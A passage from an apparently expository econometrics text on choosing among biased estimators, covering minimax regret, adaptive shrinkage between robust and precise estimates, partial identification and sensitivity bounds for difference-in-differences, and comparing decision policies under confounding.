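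Suppose half of earnings carries over, $\gamma$ is −1,000 dollars and the early lead is 1,000 dollars. The estimates then come out in the predicted order, but all are too low: matching by 1,500 dollars, matched DID by 500 and DID by 250. Minimax regret over the three estimates would select matched DID, though DID is closer to the truth. If the early lead is 4,000 dollars instead, matched DID is 500 dollars too low and DID is 500 too high.

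Park and Sasaki recommend reporting the matching and DID estimates alongside the headline figure, as lower and upper benchmarks. The true effect lies between these benchmarks in the second case but not in the first, where a reader who took them as limits on the effect would be misled.

### Adding an option can change the choice

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so it depends on which options are available. Suppose the first example also had an option C, with a loss of 9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

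| Option | Losses in states 1 and 2 | Regrets without C | Regrets with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 6 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 5 |
| B | 5 and 4 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| C | 9 and 1 | | 7 and 0 |

Adding C changes the rule's choice from A to B, although the losses of A and B stay the same and C itself is not chosen. C's loss in state 2 is so low that A's loss of 6 there now gives it a much larger regret.

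The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and called it very serious. He thought that an option the decision maker does not want should not affect the choice among the others. Economists call this requirement independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other two rules satisfy it, because minimising the worst loss picks B with or without C, and averaging over fixed probabilities always ranks A and B the same way. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that, because minimising regret violates the requirement, no single ranking of the options can represent the choices of someone who follows that rule.

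A planner could exploit this dependence to get a favoured project chosen. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is the cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a new option with the right costs.

A new option changes the regrets of the others only if it is strictly better than all of them in some state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that an option worse than an existing one in every state therefore has no effect, so the simplest kind of decoy does not work. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this weaker form of independence as one of the axioms from which it derives a minimax-regret rule.

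Defenders of minimax regret have mostly accepted that the choice depends on the menu and denied that this is a defect. Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument for the independence requirement beyond his own sense of what is reasonable. Manski thinks breaking it matters only if it leads to worse outcomes, and it need not, because no other option does at least as well as a unique minimax-regret choice in every state. He also cites Amartya Sen's argument that such axioms cannot be assessed apart from the context of the decision. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses violations of independence to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which the decision maker cannot attach probabilities. On that reading, a change from A to B is a sign that the decision maker does not know how likely the two states are.

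Savage explained how menu dependence arises, but he mainly defended regret against a different charge, that minimax rules are too pessimistic to learn from evidence. That charge applies to minimising the worst loss, as in the coin example, and it gives someone who has no probabilities a reason to use regret despite its menu dependence.

Manski's reply shows that the rule does not lead to obviously bad choices, but it does not help an evaluator decide which estimators to list. That decision matters because adding an estimator can change which of the existing ones the rule selects. This cannot happen in Park and Sasaki's setting, where each possible truth already has an estimate that matches it exactly, so further estimators cannot change the regret of the first three. It can happen when the truth may lie elsewhere. Suppose loss is absolute error, the estimates are 1.0 for matching, 1.4 for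 matched DID and 3.0 for a third estimator, and the true effect could be any of these values or −5. The rule selects matched DID, which has the smallest worst regret, 1.6. If an estimator that gives −5 is added, the worst regrets become 6.0 for matching, 6.4 for matched DID and 8.0 for the other two, so the rule selects matching even though the possible effects have not changed. An evaluator who uses the rule should therefore settle the list, and the reasons for it, before seeing the estimates.

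### When overstating and understating have different costs

The theorem assumes that an estimate 1,000 dollars too high is as bad as one 1,000 dollars too low, but often one mistake matters more. A government may spend money on a useless programme if it overestimates the benefit of training, or close a good one if it underestimates the benefit. Park and Sasaki note that matching, which gives the lowest estimate, is safest for someone who mainly fears overstatement, and DID, which gives the highest, is safest for someone who mainly fears understatement.

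The difference in costs needed to change the recommendation depends on where the middle estimate lies. Suppose matching gives an estimate of 1.0, matched DID 1.4 and DID 3.0, and overstating by a dollar costs $K$ times as much as understating by a dollar. Matching can only understate, by up to 2.0. Matched DID can overstate by up to 0.4, at a cost of $0.4K$, or understate by up to 1.6. Matching therefore has the smallest worst regret only if $K$ is above 5. If understating instead costs $K$ times as much as overstating, matched DID has a worst regret of $1.6K$ and DID has one of 2.0. A fairly mild fear of closing a good programme, with $K$ just above 1.25, is then enough to change the recommendation from matched DID to DID.

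The same issue arises when the decision is whether to adopt a policy. Manski points out that the regret of a decision rule is then the probability of the wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss of welfare. A conventional significance test controls the probability of one kind of mistake without regard to the size of the loss. In 2012 Tetenov worked out how unequally a decision maker would have to weigh the two kinds of mistake for such a test to be the minimax-regret rule. According to Opocher, for a test at the 5 per cent level, adopting a harmful policy must count about 102 times as heavily as passing up an equally beneficial one, and at the 1 per cent level about 970 times as heavily.

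*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to a decision maker who can pay for a second study. Under the minimax-regret rule, the decision maker then rejects the policy if the first estimate is below a lower threshold, adopts it if the estimate is above an upper threshold, and collects more evidence if the estimate is in between.

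## Combining a fragile estimate with a robust one

Pre-tests, selection rules and minimax regret all have the evaluator choose one estimate and drop the others. An evaluator can also report a number between two estimates. This is most useful when one is unbiased but noisy and the other is precise but may be biased. Statisticians call it shrinkage, because it pulls the noisy estimate towards the precise one. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2025), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, work out how far to pull when the size of the bias is unknown.

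### Two estimates and an unknown bias

Their main example is a 2011 study of American newspapers by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson. Its regression implies that one more newspaper in a county raises turnout in presidential elections by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille later showed that this kind of regression can mislead when effects differ between places or over time, because it may give some of those effects negative weight. Their estimator avoids this problem and gives 0.43, but with a larger standard error of 0.14.

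Write $Y_U$ for the robust estimate, $Y_R$ for the precise one, $\theta$ for the true effect and $b$ for the unknown bias. The model treats both estimates as normally distributed:

$$Y_U\sim N(\theta,\sigma_U^2),\qquad Y_R\sim N(\theta+b,\sigma_R^2)$$

The gap $Y_O=Y_R-Y_U$, here −0.17, is a noisy measurement of the bias. If the precise estimator is the best available when $b=0$, which is nearly true in this case, the gap has variance $\sigma_O^2=\sigma_U^2-\sigma_R^2$ and a standard error of 0.107.

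The robust estimate has a mean squared error (MSE) of $0.14^2$, and the precise one has an MSE of $b^2+0.09^2$, where $b$ is its bias. The precise estimate therefore has the lower MSE only if its bias is smaller than 0.107 in absolute value. The data are a poor guide to whether it is, because a test at the 5 per cent level would detect a bias of 0.107 in only 17 per cent of samples.

A blog post, *Local asymptotic minimax, and nearly-true models*, describes a similar problem in surveys that measure some variables only for a subsample. An estimator that relies on a model of the outcome is more precise than one that uses only the known sampling probabilities. But an error in the model can cancel this gain in precision even when it is too small for the data to reliably reject the model.

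### When the evaluator knows a limit on the bias

Suppose first that the evaluator knows the bias is no larger than some limit $B$ in either direction. The best estimator, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case MSE within that limit, subtracts an estimate of the bias from $Y_R$. When $B$ is no larger than $\sigma_O$, it has a simple form:

$$\hat\theta_B=Y_R-B\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{B\,Y_O}{\sigma_O^2}\right)$$

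The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the correction never exceeds the limit $B$. The formula comes from treating $-B$ and $B$ as the only possible biases, equally likely beforehand, and averaging them with weights based on how well each fits the observed gap. The newspaper estimate is 0.29 with a limit of 0.05 and 0.36 with a limit of 0.107. A limit of zero gives the precise estimate, 0.26, and no limit gives the robust one, 0.43.

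The answer therefore depends heavily on $B$. If the true bias is larger than the chosen $B$, the MSE can grow without bound.

### Adaptation regret

Armstrong and colleagues compare each estimator with an oracle who knows the limit and uses the best estimator for it. Let $R^*(B)$ be the oracle's worst-case MSE. The adaptation regret of an estimator is the ratio

$$A(B,\hat\theta)=\frac{\max_{|b|\le B}\text{MSE}(\hat\theta)}{R^*(B)}$$

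A ratio of 1.44 means that the estimator's worst-case MSE is 44 per cent above the oracle's. The optimally adaptive estimator minimizes the largest ratio over all possible limits.

Ordinary regret subtracts the loss of the best option on a list, so adding an option can change the choice. Adaptation regret divides by the best result any estimator could achieve, which does not depend on the list. Adaptation regret still depends on which limits the evaluator considers possible and on the decision to divide. Armstrong and colleagues note that subtracting the oracle's MSE would lead to a different estimator, but they prefer the ratio because it does not change with the units of measurement.

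The optimally adaptive estimator has no formula, so they computed it numerically and published lookup tables. Soft-thresholding is a close substitute that an evaluator can do by hand. If the gap is smaller than $\lambda\sigma_O$, the evaluator reports the precise estimate. If it is larger, the evaluator starts from the robust estimate and moves it towards the precise one by $\lambda\sigma_O$. The best threshold depends only on how the two variances compare, and is roughly

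$$\lambda\approx 0.45-0.24\,\ln(\sigma_R^2/\sigma_U^2)$$

For the newspapers, the exact threshold is 0.64 standard errors. The gap between the estimates is larger, at 1.59 standard errors, so the evaluator lowers the robust estimate of 0.43 by $0.64\times0.107=0.07$ and reports 0.36. A conventional pre-test, which switches to the robust estimate only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, would keep the fragile estimate of 0.26.

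The table shows how three rules perform in the normal model, with the MSE of always using the robust estimate set to 1.

| True bias, in percentage points | Always use the precise estimate | Pre-test at 1.96 | Soft-thresholding at 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.21 | 2.77 | 1.85 | 1.13 |
| 0.43 | 9.85 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

The pre-test does worst when the bias is moderate, because the bias is then large enough to matter but the test often misses it. Soft-thresholding has no sudden switch, so a small change in the gap never moves the estimate by much. When the bias is very large, the pre-test does better because it almost always selects the robust estimate, whereas soft-thresholding still moves the estimate 0.07 points in the wrong direction.

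No combination can have a lower MSE than the robust estimate at every possible bias. Soft-thresholding has an MSE 40 per cent lower than the robust estimate's when there is no bias, but up to about 25 per cent higher when the bias is large.

The optimally adaptive estimator's MSE is at most 44 per cent higher than the oracle's, and soft-thresholding's is at most 46 per cent higher. For the pre-test, Armstrong and colleagues give a maximum of 118 per cent in their introductory example and 134 per cent in their detailed results. Both figures are for the same variance ratio, and a direct calculation from the normal model supports the higher one. Always using the robust estimate can make the MSE up to 145 per cent higher than the oracle's, because it gives up all the extra precision available when the bias is zero.

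Armstrong and colleagues favour soft-thresholding over the optimal rule. Its adaptation regret is 2 percentage points higher, but its MSE is never more than 25 per cent above that of the robust estimate, compared with 39 per cent for the optimal rule. An older proposal by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille weights the robust estimate by $T^2/(T^2+1)$, where $T$ is the gap between the two estimates, measured in standard errors. It gives 0.38 and is more cautious than soft-thresholding. Its worst MSE is 15 per cent above the robust estimate's but 68 per cent above the oracle's.

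They also offer a social argument for adapting. Researchers who trust the precise estimate would prefer a different limit $B$ from those who distrust it. If the largest adaptation regret is small, each group loses little by accepting the common estimate, but the argument fails when that regret is large.

### Job training and schooling

The method works best on the job training data. The randomised trial gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the effect, 1,794 dollars with a standard error of 668. Armstrong and colleagues add two estimates that replace the trial's control group with men from the Current Population Survey and adjust for recorded characteristics. Using the full survey sample gives 794 dollars, with a standard error of 618. Dropping people whose estimated probability of training is below 10 or above 90 per cent gives 1,362 dollars, with a standard error of 741.

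They assume that dropping these people does not increase the bias. The oracle then knows whether both survey estimates are unbiased, only the trimmed one is, or neither is.

| Rule | Estimate, in dollars | Worst excess over the oracle's MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 1,794 | 26% |
| Pre-tests | 1,629 | 47.5% |
| Adaptive | 1,596 | 7.8% |

The pre-tests reject the hypothesis that all three estimates measure the same effect, but not the hypothesis that the trial and the trimmed sample do, so the pre-test rule combines those two. Its estimate is only 33 dollars from the adaptive one, but the two rules would perform differently over repeated samples. Relative to the trial alone, the adaptive rule lowers the MSE by 14.5 per cent if both survey estimates are unbiased and raises it by at most 7.7 per cent if neither is. Both changes are modest because the survey estimates are hardly more precise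 than the trial.

Schooling is a much harder case. In 1991 Angrist and Krueger estimated how much an extra year of school adds to men's earnings. A simple regression gives about 7.1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.03 points, but men who stay at school longer may differ in other ways that affect their pay. A second estimate, which uses only the differences in schooling associated with season of birth, gives 10.2 per cent, with a standard error of 2.4 points. It avoids the bias if season of birth affects earnings only through schooling.

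The two estimates differ by 1.3 standard errors. The adaptive estimator, soft-thresholding and the pre-test all give 7.1 per cent, the same result as ignoring the robust estimate. If the simple regression is unbiased, its mean squared error (MSE) is about 5,000 times smaller than the robust estimate's. To keep its MSE within a reasonable multiple of the oracle's, a rule must therefore follow the regression closely, which is dangerous if the regression is biased. The optimally adaptive rule can have an MSE 505 per cent above the oracle's and 465 per cent above the robust estimate's. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a sceptic is unlikely to accept this rule.

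To remedy this, Armstrong and colleagues cap the worst-case MSE, for instance at 50 per cent above that of the robust estimate. The soft threshold then falls from 2.10 to 0.71, and the estimate becomes $10.2-0.71\times2.4=8.5$ per cent. The optimal rule under the same cap gives 8.0. But if the regression is unbiased, both rules could now have an MSE more than 170 times the oracle's. Armstrong and colleagues think the danger of a large bias probably matters more here. That is sensible, but the method was meant to make such judgements about bias unnecessary.

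### When neither estimate is known to be unbiased

Combining estimates this way requires one that the evaluator knows to be unbiased. A randomised trial can supply one for people like its participants. The robust newspaper estimate is less certain to be unbiased, because it is also a form of difference-in-differences (DID) and so relies on parallel trends. Combining the estimates protects against bias from uneven effects but not against diverging trends, which could distort both estimates.

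The invented training figures include no robust estimate. Matching gives 1,000 dollars, DID gives 3,000, and either could be right. Suppose a large sample reduces the standard error of the gap to 50 dollars. With a threshold of 0.64, soft-thresholding moves the estimate labelled robust 32 dollars toward the other one. It therefore gives 2,968 dollars if the evaluator labels DID as robust and 1,032 dollars if the evaluator labels matching as robust, and the evaluator cannot tell from the data which label is correct.

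*Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) extends adaptation regret to a setting where every estimate may be biased. It considers how to measure an effect on something abstract, such as wealth, through several imperfect indicators. The method averages the estimated effects, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. This average can reduce biases that point in different directions, but if every indicator overstates the effect by the same amount, so does the average.

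Lau applies the method to a Covid-era trial of cash transfers in Ghana that measured social distancing in six ways. The original index showed a positive effect, significant at the 1 per cent level, partly because it gave a negative weight to the outcome with the largest negative effect. With Lau's weights, the effect is smaller and not significant even at the 10 per cent level. Under a worst-case criterion, it becomes significant at the 5 per cent level if the researcher assumes that two of the indicators are more biased than the rest and reduces their weight enough. Readers can therefore see how strong an assumption the conclusion needs.

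### Confidence intervals cannot adapt in the same way

An estimator can have a lower MSE when the bias is small, but Armstrong and Kolesár showed in 2021 that its confidence interval mostly cannot be shorter too. An interval that contains the truth 95 per cent of the time regardless of the bias must have an average length close to that of the ordinary interval around the robust estimate, even when the bias is near zero.

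The spread of an adaptive estimate around the truth depends on the bias relative to the standard error, $b/\sigma_O$. When the bias is about as large as the noise, no sample is large enough to estimate this ratio precisely. The evaluator would have to know that the bias is small to report a shorter interval safely, but the data show only that no large bias was detected.

In the newspaper example, the ordinary interval around the robust estimate is 0.43 plus or minus 0.27. Centring an interval of the same length on the soft-thresholding estimate gives 0.36 plus or minus 0.27. This second interval contains the true effect between 92 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the bias. To guarantee 95 per cent, the evaluator has to widen it to plus or minus 0.30, which makes it longer than the ordinary interval, which doesn't use the precise estimate. Using a pre-test to choose between the two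 ordinary intervals is much worse, because coverage can fall to 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that some researchers may accept lower worst-case coverage in exchange for a shorter interval or higher best-case coverage, and that they could report both coverage figures.

The same limit appears when statisticians estimate a whole curve without knowing how smooth it is. Lepski's method can use the data to choose a good amount of averaging. But Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved that confidence intervals cannot be adapted to unknown smoothness in this way. If they must keep their coverage for all the curves considered, they shrink no faster with sample size than intervals designed for the roughest curves. Knowing something about the curve's shape can allow an exception. Cai and Low, in *Adaptive estimation of linear functionals under different performance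 measures*, add that centring an interval on an adaptive estimate often gives either poor coverage or unnecessary length.

Shrinkage can therefore help an evaluator who needs one number for a budget forecast, but it is much less useful to one who has to give a range of plausible effects.

### Different attitudes lead to different criteria

Adaptation regret is one criterion among several, and researchers have also used worst-case MSE and the length of confidence intervals. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, ask which criterion a researcher should use when the model may be wrong. They start from axioms, which are conditions that a person's preferences between estimators might satisfy, and derive the criterion that follows from each set. All their criteria judge an estimator by the quantity

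$$\max_{\theta,\,P}\big\{E_P[\text{loss}]-c_\theta(P)\big\}$$

Here $P$ is a possible distribution of the data, and the penalty $c_\theta(P)$ is larger for distributions that the researcher finds less plausible. The penalty is zero for the distribution that the model predicts. The researcher prefers the estimator with the smallest value.

In their example, two teams carry out a trial, and the researcher trusts the first more than the second. A researcher with constraint preferences chooses a set of possible distributions, penalizes none of them, and rules out all others. If the set places no restrictions on the second team's data, the researcher treats fabrication as no less plausible than careful work. This criterion follows from an axiom called certainty independence, which requires that the researcher's preference between estimators stay the same when a coin toss might replace the chosen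 estimator with a procedure whose loss is fixed.

Under multiplier preferences, the penalty rises steadily with a distribution's distance from the model, at a rate set by a constant $\lambda$ (unrelated to the soft threshold). Their main axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle. Applied to pre-tests, it requires that a researcher's choice between two estimators for samples that pass a test not depend on what the researcher would do with samples that fail. But multiplier preferences treat errors by either team alike, so Andrews and colleagues propose constrained multiplier preferences, which rule out some departures completely and penalise the rest by distance.

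These attitudes can lead to quite different estimates from the same data. For example, a researcher might have a precise estimate with a variance of 1 and a robust one with a variance of 2, and fully trust the part of the model behind the robust estimate. Under the constrained multiplier criterion with squared error, the best rule is a weighted average of the two. Their formula gives the robust estimate a weight of about 60 per cent when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 6 per cent when $\lambda$ is 10.

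The researcher also fixes these weights before seeing the gap between the estimates. Armstrong and colleagues reject fixed weights because an unlimited bias in the precise estimate would then cause an unlimited error. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about bias. Armstrong and colleagues allow a bias of any size without penalty, while the multiplier criterion treats larger departures from the model as less plausible.

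The best rule also depends on how much the researcher trusts. If the researcher is sure only that misspecification leaves the averages of the trusted quantities unchanged, the best rule under squared error is still ordinary maximum likelihood, which pools the two teams' data as if the model were correct. The best rule gives the trusted team's data extra weight only if the researcher is also sure how much those averages vary from sample to sample. In an April 2026 revision, Andrews and colleagues add that the common practice of using only the trusted parts of a model is not optimal unless the researcher is extremely averse to misspecification.

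These theorems do not identify a single correct criterion, because an axiom can show that a criterion fits a certain attitude but not that everyone ought to have that attitude. Someone who suspects the second team of fabricating data and someone who suspects it of minor carelessness should use different estimators, and neither is making a statistical mistake. Both can state their attitude before they see the estimates, so that readers who disagree know what to change.

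Andrews and colleagues also look for a rule that works reasonably well for every value of $\lambda$. In a simple one-parameter case, soft-thresholding again comes close to the best adaptive rule they could find, and its result is at worst about 1.5 times the result for a known $\lambda$. They leave readers to decide whether a 50 per cent increase is acceptable. Even this rule requires the researcher to say which part of the model remains valid when the rest fails, a choice they call unavoidable.

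## Reporting a range instead of picking an assumption

Combining estimates works best when the evaluator knows that one of them is unbiased. An evaluator without such an estimate can drop the assumption that the data cannot check and report the identified set, which contains every value of the estimand that remains possible. Econometricians call the estimand partially identified when this set contains more than one value but not every logically possible value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts this approach with an older view that researchers either found assumptions strong enough to give one answer or learned nothing of value.

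### The worst-case range

Suppose a programme has 100 cases, of which 60 succeeded, 20 failed and 20 have no recorded outcome. Among the 80 known cases the success rate is 75 per cent. Write $q$ for the unknown rate among the other 20. The overall rate is then

$$P(\text{success})=0.75\times0.80+q\times0.20=0.60+0.20\,q$$

Since $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the success rate is between 60 and 80 per cent. The width of this range is the share of outcomes that are missing, so 10,000 cases with the same proportions would give the same range. If the 100 cases are a random sample from a larger population, each end of the range also has a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points, which shrinks as the sample grows.

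Researchers often avoid reporting a range by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it was. Under this assumption, $q$ and the overall rate are both 75 per cent. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised trial. For example, people for whom a programme failed may be less likely to answer a follow-up letter. There are many weaker assumptions between assuming nothing about the missing cases and assuming they are like the rest.

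| Assumption about the 20 unknown cases | Possible success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 80% |
| They succeeded no more often than the known cases | 60% to 75% |
| They also succeeded at least half as often as the known cases | 67.5% to 75% |
| They succeeded exactly as often as the known cases | 75% |

Each row narrows the range by assuming more. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, a trade-off that Manski named the law of decreasing credibility in 2003. The law does not establish how credible a particular assumption is. Manski doubts that "credible" has a deep definition, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines it as "believable" and defines "believable" as "credible."

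Assumptions that link groups can narrow a range a great deal. In an example from Manski, the records of three clinicians limit their patients' survival rates to 40–70, 20–60 and 50–100 per cent. If all three groups have the same survival rate, it must lie in all three ranges, so between 50 and 60 per cent. The lower limit comes from the third range and the upper limit from the second, so the first range does not affect the result, even though it is the narrowest.

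The data can also refute such an assumption. If the third range had been 65 to 100 per cent, it would not overlap with the second, and the groups' survival rates would have to differ by at least 5 percentage points. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) handles this case by letting the rates differ by up to a constant $c$. At $c=0$ the rates must be equal, and a large enough $c$ gives the same range as making no assumption. The smallest $c$ that leaves at least one possible value is called the falsification point.

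Relaxing an assumption by degrees like this is called a sensitivity analysis. Partial identification gives one range for one set of assumptions, while a sensitivity analysis usually starts with an assumption strong enough to give a single answer and shows how the range widens as the evaluator weakens it. The evaluator can then report a breakdown value, which is the largest departure from the assumption at which the conclusion still holds. Suppose the programme must succeed 70 per cent of the time to keep its funding. It passes if at least half of the 20 unknown cases succeeded, so the evaluator only has to judge whether fewer than half could have succeeded.

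### Ranges for treatment effects

When the aim is to estimate an effect, everyone has a missing outcome. Let $z$ be the treatment a person received and $y(t)$ the outcome under treatment $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The people who received something else take the place of the 20 unknown cases:

$$P(z=t)\,E[y\mid z=t]\ \le\ E[y(t)]\ \le\ P(z=t)\,E[y\mid z=t]+P(z\ne t)$$

In the earlier example, doctors gave a stronger drug to frail patients without recording frailty. Half of all patients received it, and 48 per cent of those recovered. If everyone received it, the cure rate would therefore be between 24 and 74 per cent. This range contains the true figure of 60 per cent, which the standard off-policy estimators missed. An evaluator who knows that the doctors tended to give the drug to patients who were harder to cure can assume that the other patients would have done at least as well on it,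 which narrows the range to between 48 and 74 per cent.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses the same bound when the target policy would take some actions that the logging policy never took. If the target policy would take such actions a tenth of the time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the range for its value is 0.1 wide.

The range for an effect, the difference between two such averages, is much less informative. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is always 100 percentage points wide, and it always includes zero because any data are compatible with a treatment that changed nobody's outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that this range is half as wide as the one without data, but often of little practical interest. The approach also fails when outcomes have no upper limit. Even if the invented trainees could have earned at most 20,000 dollars without training, the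 effect could be anything from a loss of 11,750 dollars to a gain of 8,250.

### Limiting departures from parallel trends

Earlier periods can supply a more useful limit. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace exactly parallel trends with a restriction on how much worse the departure can be after the programme than before it. With one period after the programme, their relative-magnitudes version is

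$$|\delta_{post}|\ \le\ \bar M\,\max|\delta_{pre}|$$

where the maximum is over the early periods. The difference-in-differences (DID) figure equals the true effect plus $\delta_{post}$, so the effect lies within $\bar M\max|\delta_{pre}|$ of it. In the invented training data DID gives 3,000 dollars and the early departure is 500 dollars.

| $\bar M$ | Possible effect, in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
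| 1 | 2,500 to 3,500 |
| 2 | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| 6 | 0 to 6,000 |

The range includes the matched DID estimate of 2,000 dollars once $\bar M$ reaches 2, and the matching estimate of 1,000 dollars once it reaches 4. The whole range is positive only if $\bar M$ is below 6.

A second version limits how much the slope of the gap between the groups can change from one period to the next. With a limit of zero, the early trend continues in a straight line and the effect is 3,500 dollars. This version suits an evaluator who worries about slow drift, while the relative magnitudes version suits one who worries about shocks like past ones.

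The documentation for HonestDiD, a software package that implements both versions, applies them to the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The example compares the share of low-income childless adults who had insurance in states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 with the share in states that had not done so by the end of 2015.

| $\bar M$ | 95 per cent interval for the 2014 effect, in percentage points |
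|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 to 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 to 8.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 to 8.8 |

Coverage therefore rose unless the later departure could have been about twice the largest earlier one. Under the slope version, the interval first includes zero when the limit is between 2 and 3 percentage points. (The documentation gives it as 0.03 percentage points, but the outcome is a share, so 0.03 is 3 points.)

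These intervals allow for sampling error in both the early gaps and the effect, so noisy early data widen them, whereas the same noise makes an ordinary pre-test easier to pass. The evaluator does not have to defend a single limit, because readers can look up the row for the limit they believe. Every row still depends on the assumption that early departures are a guide to later ones, which is false for sellers that a firm chose based on past sales.

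### Comparing two policies directly

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know which of two policies is better. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that the range for the difference between two policies can be far narrower than their separate ranges suggest. The paper considers cases where the existing policy relies partly on unrecorded information and outcomes are available only for the people it selected. Suppose doctors have been choosing which patients to test for a disease, and a hospital is considering using an algorithm instead.

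| Who would test the patient | Patients | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and algorithm | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Doctors only | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Algorithm only | 10 | ? | ? |
| Neither | 60 | ? | ? |

A decision is correct if it tests a sick patient or spares a healthy one. The algorithm is correct for between 19 and 89 patients and the doctors for between 15 and 85. Both policies leave the 60 patients in the last row untested, so they are right or wrong about them together. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this. The result runs from 66 fewer correct decisions for the algorithm than for the doctors to 74 more, but the low figure requires counting those 60 patients as sick when scoring the algorithm and as healthy when scoring the doctors.

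The comparison depends only on patients about whom the algorithm and the doctors disagree. Among those whom only the doctors would test, the algorithm is right about seven and the doctors about three, so the algorithm leads by four. Among those whom only the algorithm would test, that lead could grow or shrink by up to ten. The algorithm's correct decisions minus the doctors' therefore lie between −6 and +14.

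The main theorem of Guerdan and colleagues gives the minimum improvement for several performance measures. For accuracy, the direct range is narrower by at least $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the width of the range for the share of people who are healthy and selected by neither policy. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.60, and the width of the accuracy range falls by 120 points, from 140 to 20. The range for positive predictive value, the share of selected people who are sick, is no narrower because this measure excludes people whom neither policy selects.

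The direct range in the example still includes zero, and Guerdan and colleagues say that ranges without further assumptions tend to be uninformative. Suppose the hospital is confident that at most 20 per cent of the patients in each of the last two rows are sick. The direct range then runs from −6 to −2, so the doctors are more accurate. Under the same assumption, separate ranges would give −18 to +10, which doesn't show whether the doctors are more accurate.

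Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on about 48,000 synthetic records modelled on those of patients whom doctors had assessed for a preventive care programme. They compared the doctors' decisions, which drew on a risk score and the doctors' own impressions, with enrolling patients by predicted cost alone. The measure was negative predictive value, the share of people left out who did not need the programme. To get a useful range, they assumed a limit on how far unrecorded information could have changed a patient's odds of enrolment.

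The direct range showed the algorithm doing worse in every group except white patients under 65. Separate ranges supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. But in simulations with small samples, the narrower direct range contained the truth less often than the wider one, because it left less room for estimation error.

### Deciding when the range includes harm

Suppose a new programme could change earnings by anything from a loss of 1,000 dollars per person to a gain of 3,000. A decision-maker using maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, would reject the programme because doing nothing cannot lower earnings. One using minimax regret would adopt it, because adopting can fall short of the best choice by at most 1,000 dollars per person, while rejecting can fall short by 3,000.

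If the government can give the programme to a fraction $a$ of people, it can do better still. The regret per person is $3{,}000(1-a)$ if the programme works as well as possible and $1{,}000a$ if it does as much harm as possible. The two are equal at $a=0.75$, where the worst regret is only 750 dollars. For a range from $L$ below zero to $U$ above it, the best fraction is

$$a=\frac{U}{U-L}$$

Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Choosing the 75 per cent by lottery would also create the randomised trial that the evaluator lacked. A single draw with a 75 per cent chance of adoption for the whole population would have the same average regret but expose everyone to the same mistake.

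This calculation treats the range as known. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) finds a problem with each of the usual criteria when evaluators have to estimate the range from a sample.

A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. When normally distributed sampling error is the only source of uncertainty about the effect, this requirement leaves only rules that adopt a policy if the estimate exceeds some cut-off. Under partial identification with normally distributed data, it eliminates no rules, not even one that adopts a policy only after bad results. This is because some averages of the data are compatible with both benefit and harm, so a rule that adopts the policy more often at those averages does better if the policy is beneficial and worse if it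 is harmful.

Maximin has the opposite fault. If the decision maker knows how well the status quo performs and the new policy might be worse, keeping the status quo is a maximin rule regardless of the data. If both policies could be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically has the same worst case, so maximin can't be used to choose between them.

Minimax regret uses the data, but many different rules can satisfy it. In the paper's main example, a government has estimates of a policy's effect from two other countries and assumes a limit on how much the effect can differ between similar countries. With numbers based on an earlier empirical study, the effect at home could differ by up to 18.75 from the effect in the most similar country, whose estimate has a standard error of 3.9.

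Adopting the policy whenever that country's estimate is positive is risky. If the true effect there is 4, the estimate is positive about 85 per cent of the time, but the effect at home could be −14.75. The average regret would then be about 12.5, while the best possible rules keep it below 9.4 by giving the policy to only part of the population when the estimate is close to zero. The table applies the paper's formulas for an older rule and a new one, which have the same worst-case regret.

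| Estimate from the most similar country | Estimated range at home | Share treated, older rule | Share treated, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18.75 to 18.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | −8.75 to 28.75 | 76% | 77% |
| 20 | 1.25 to 38.75 | 92% | 100% |

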